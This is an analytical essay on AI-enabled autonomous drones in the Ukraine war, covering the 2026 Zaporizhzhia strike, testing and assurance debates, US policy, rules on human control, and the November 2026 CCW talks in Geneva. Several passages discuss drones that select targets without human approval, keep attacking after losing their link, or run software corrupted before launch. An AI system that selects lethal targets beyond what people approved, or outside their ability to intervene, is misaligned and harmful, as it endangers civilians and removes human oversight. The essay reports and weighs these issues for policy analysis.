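On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had used an experimental AI targeting system. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas.

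The drone flew in a group of about six Molniyas, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes the same setup in a drone that hit another Ukrainian facility. The lack of a radio link alone would not prove that the drones flew without an operator, because Russia also flies Molniyas on fibre-optic cables, and those can do without a radio too. The onboard computer provides stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said it was unencrypted, so experts could see terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

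Outsiders have checked only part of this. Times reporters photographed Nvidia computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from the pictures, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The pictures confirm the hardware but not what the software did. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

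The Insider reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station and that its software selected a target only in the last stretch of the flight. The system had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching one.

Many descriptions of the strike leave out the human part of the decision. Dubow writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) that the drone determined targets on its own. Semafor reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar, quoted by The Insider, was more careful, calling it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system caused civilian deaths.

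Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on whether its target was the petrol station, which a person approved before launch, or a particular propane tank, which the software selected without anyone's approval. Under the American directive, an operator can also select a specific group of targets, and the tanks at one petrol station might qualify. The software still had much less freedom than in the 2024 test, where it could reportedly attack anything in an area.

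The software was apparently aiming at a tank and flew badly, so the deaths do not seem to have resulted from a machine selecting people as targets. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building, but hitting the tank instead might have killed more people.

The strike was also part of a longer series of experiments. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea, using AI systems that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

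### Which assessments events have overtaken

Bendett said in December 2025 that most drones are human-controlled, and this is still true. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that the two armies had so far used machine vision at scale only in the final stage, after an operator had chosen the target. By then most of Russia's small FPV drones were controlled through fibre-optic cable, which an army has little reason to use without a pilot. President Zelenskyy also spoke of AI leading battlefield decisions as a future change. NPR reported on October 29, 2026 that he had warned it could happen as soon as the following year.

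Exceptions to human control have become harder to dismiss, though. In May 2025 Bendett said Russia's AI-enabled drones were not autonomous and still needed an operator to approve the target. That was probably already untrue of the V2U, and it is no longer a reliable description of Russia's drones in general. His statement in December that fully autonomous swarms had not appeared is also doubtful, because Russia was reportedly testing groups of up to six drones in May. It is still true if "swarm" means a large group that divides up its tasks. Ukraine's Hornet drones reportedly hunt supply trucks far behind the front, which suggests that autonomous target selection has moved beyond isolated tests.

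Bendett's January 2025 reading of Russian claims was reasonable when he had only boasts without technical details, but it is less useful now that investigators can examine computers and code from recovered drones. Open sources can also lag far behind events. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine had tested an autonomous weapon on people about half a year before that essay appeared, and the public did not learn of it for two years. "No confirmed case" accurately described the public record, but it was weak evidence that nobody had tried such a weapon.

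All of these assessments predate the 2026 reports. Bendett discussed drone warfare on the Drone Wars Podcast in August 2026, but CNAS's announcement, *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026), mentions neither the 2024 test nor the Zaporizhzhia strike. It is dated August 19, five days before Semafor relayed the Times's findings.

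## What does his account imply for AI safety and arms control?

In December 2025, Jacobsen asked Bendett about the ethics of autonomous weapons, and Bendett named three risks. The main one, in his view, is letting a system decide "what is or isn't a target" where civilians and fighters mix. He also worries that an enemy could hack or corrupt such a system, and even turn it against its own operators. The third risk is that it is unclear who is responsible if software attacks the wrong person.

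A drone that ignores radio signals to resist jamming also can't be hacked in flight. But someone could still corrupt its software before launch, through an update or a bought component, and one corrupted file could reach thousands of drones. A pilot who approves each target might notice if the software marked his own side's trucks. Without a pilot, the first sign of the error could be an attack on those trucks.

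The law on responsibility is clearer than Bendett's question suggests. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and direct an attack, so commanders remain responsible for the autonomous weapons they use. In practice, it is hard to decide what a commander should have known. Suppose he sends a drone to attack trucks because its developers told him it rarely mistakes cars for trucks, and the drone kills a family in a car. Whether he was reckless depends largely on how well anyone had tested that claim.

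### The case for faster testing

In a January 2024 essay, Bendett and Jane Pinelis, chief AI engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that the biggest obstacle to giving American soldiers AI-enabled systems was AI assurance, the testing and review meant to show that a system works as intended before anyone uses it. The Defense Department lacked the test sites, methods, money and staff for this work.

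They wrote that American caution assumes the country has three to five years to build this infrastructure and to test and redesign its systems. They thought it would probably need them sooner. The United States might then have to choose between fielding AI weapons with unknown risks and fighting with mostly traditional weapons against an enemy that had accepted those risks. They called for urgent spending on assurance and rejected the Russian practice of testing such systems in combat, which they said would violate the department's ethical principles.

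The essay overstates one obstacle, the review process under Directive 3000.09. Bendett and Pinelis write that the directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass reviews before development and before fielding. But most of the drones Bendett describes are semi-autonomous, so they would not need the directive's senior review.

Urging speed probably feeds the arms race to some extent. Russian analysts can make the same argument about American weapons, and if Bendett is right about rapid copying, they will act on it. The essay also relies partly on Russian claims that he and Pinelis could not verify. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, warns in Small Wars Journal that states may start adapting to autonomous weapons before anyone confirms that they exist. A volunteer group's boast could therefore speed up an American programme.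 Spending on test sites is less provocative than spending on weapons, and it would reduce the temptation to field untested software. But it would also bring tested weapons into service sooner, and rivals would respond to them.

Testing is also unlikely to keep up with the software. Mako points out that military institutions set rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it, but a software update can expand what the same weapon does a week later. Suppose an army will accept a drone only if it attacks a civilian vehicle in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. To be 95 percent confident of that, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without such a mistake. If an update the next week changes how the drone recognises vehicles, they can no longer rely on those trials.

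Computers can run many of these trials on recorded video. Bendett told Jacobsen that Ukraine had collected about two million hours of battlefield footage by December 2024. But thousands of frames of the same truck aren't thousands of independent trials, and old footage doesn't show the enemy's newest decoys.

Bendett also wants soldiers to have more say in what they need and how it changes. That would help with drones that miss, because crews notice misses quickly. But a crew may never learn that a drone out of contact hit the wrong person, so feedback from the front is likely to improve hit rates faster than it improves the choice of targets. An army could reasonably release updates to steering software quickly and any change to target selection more slowly.

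### American policy since 2024

US policy has since changed more on speed than on assurance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also orders some of what Bendett and Pinelis wanted, including standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range if funds are available. The testing methods were due by October 3, though they may remain classified. The updated Directive 3000.09 was due a month before that, but in early December there was still no public sign of it.

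The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational test office by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help testers find problems that no single unit would see.

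The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. The memo's mission statement is about building affordable unmanned systems rapidly and does not mention testing.

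Developers are also less able to withhold a model they consider unready. The Pentagon now requires companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If companies cannot set such limits, more depends on the government's own testing.

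### What jamming does to a rule

Better testing would not settle how much control a person must keep. Many proposed rules rely on someone being able to intervene during an attack, but jamming can make that impossible. The table compares four possible rules.

| What the rule requires | If jamming cuts the link | Who chooses the individual target |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision throughout the attack | The drone must break off or violate the rule | Person or software |
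| Approval of a specific target | The drone can finish, but nobody can call it off | Person |
| Approval of a specific group of targets | The drone can finish if it can still identify the group | Software, within the group |
| Approval of an area and a type of target | The drone can keep searching | Software |

A rule that requires live supervision is easy to understand, and a fibre-optic drone can comply with it. But if the rule applied to radio-controlled drones, an enemy could stop any attack by switching on a jammer. Armies would have the strongest reason to break the rule where it mattered. The Senate committee's draft has a similar problem, since it would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or end an attack. A strict reading would exclude any autonomous weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link.

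A pilot's approval of a specific target still applies after jamming cuts the link, as in the earlier example of the supply truck, but he can no longer call off the strike. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for a civilian to walk into view. A drone that locks on much farther away, or flies for 20 minutes after approval, creates a greater risk. A sensible rule would therefore require approval and limit the time between approval and impact.

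Groups of targets are harder. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if they attacked the wrong ones. If the drones do search, a person has in effect approved an area, and the software chooses what to attack inside it.

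Carey goes further and calls the requirement for a person to approve every strike "effectively dead". He argues that it depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator who isn't overloaded, and that the war has undermined all three. He is right that someone who approves a stream of suggestions within seconds may not exercise much judgement. But terminal guidance needs a link only until the pilot has approved the target, and Carey concedes that fibre-optic drones can stay connected throughout. A person still chooses the target in most attacks in Ukraine, so his claim is too strong as a description of the war.

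### Maps, standards or a treaty

Carey instead proposes moving the human decision earlier. Commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each one, and decide how much autonomy to allow there and for how long. Every weapon would carry a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could choose its own targets from a defined class. Near a hospital, a drone would need a higher rating to do so. Otherwise, a person would have to decide.

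The crew would load these limits before launch. The drone could apply them under jamming using its clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. Once the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode. Armies already use "kill boxes", areas where commanders permit attacks for a set period. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone has bombed a target it picked itself while relying on a map drawn by a person.

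The system's main advantage is that it gives investigators a named person, a time and a recorded decision, which partly answers Bendett's question about responsibility. However, inertial navigation drifts, so a drone may misidentify which cell it is in. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for cells where its possible error is too large. A more serious problem is that people can move after the commander has rated a cell. If a family drives into an "empty" cell an hour later, the drone still has to recognise them as civilians. Maps can reduce how often software has to make the choice Bendett worries about, but they do not improve how well it chooses.

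Mako prefers international standards for testing, evaluation and accountability to a total ban, which he thinks adversaries may ignore or get around. States might accept such standards more readily, since no army wants drones that attack its own soldiers. But states can hide test results as well as weapons. Mako's proposals are also hard to reconcile with each other. He wants human judgement to stay in every decision to kill, but he also wants the Pentagon to specify when people can be taken out of the loop.

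Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a legally binding treaty. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, says that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already deploying the technology (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). A treaty could set one standard for every member and bring heavier consequences for violators, whereas the limits a commander sets on a map apply only to his own forces. But it would not directly bind armed groups or criminals, and Bendett told Jacobsen that both are already arming themselves with FPV and fibre-optic drones.

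### Checking the software

Outsiders would struggle to check compliance with any of these rules. Counting drones, as inspectors count tanks or missiles, would not show which ones are allowed to choose targets. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. That limit comes from the drone's settings and the army's procedures, and an update could remove it after inspectors leave.

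Evidence may also be scarce after an attack. Mako notes that a drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators learned much about the Zaporizhzhia strike because the drone's computer was unencrypted, a mistake Russia can easily correct.

The Senate draft would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A drone that explodes on impact may destroy its records, so before launch the army would also need to save the software version, permitted targets and geographic limits. Such records would help a government investigate its own commanders, but they would do much less to reassure an enemy, who would have to trust the government to hand over the real files.

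### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition was already casting doubt on the talks in September.

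Before the CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, says a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

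Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the other countries continued informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

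At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By Løvold's account, Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. The final text says that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts is to report back in 2028. The instrument could be binding or optional, and every member keeps its veto.

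Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description is more accurate, since the text keeps the talks going without committing anyone to a rule. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could then agree on one without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined, so it probably wouldn't restrict Russia's drones in Ukraine.

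Russia's refusal contrasts with some views among its experts. In their January 2025 Modern War Institute essay, Bendett and Kirichenko report that many Russian experts fear military AI could get out of control and call for global regulation "in the interests of all humanity." The same experts doubt that states can ban it while wars are undecided. Other Russian military writers emphasise the benefits of military AI, such as less danger to crews. The reluctance is not only Russian, since Bendett and Kirichenko write that survival often outweighs ethical concerns about autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

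Bendett reports these views without taking a side. In his essays with Pinelis and Kirichenko and his interview with Jacobsen, he raises questions about control and responsibility but neither endorses nor opposes a treaty. His recommendations concern how Western governments test and buy weapons, and a government could follow them with or without a treaty.
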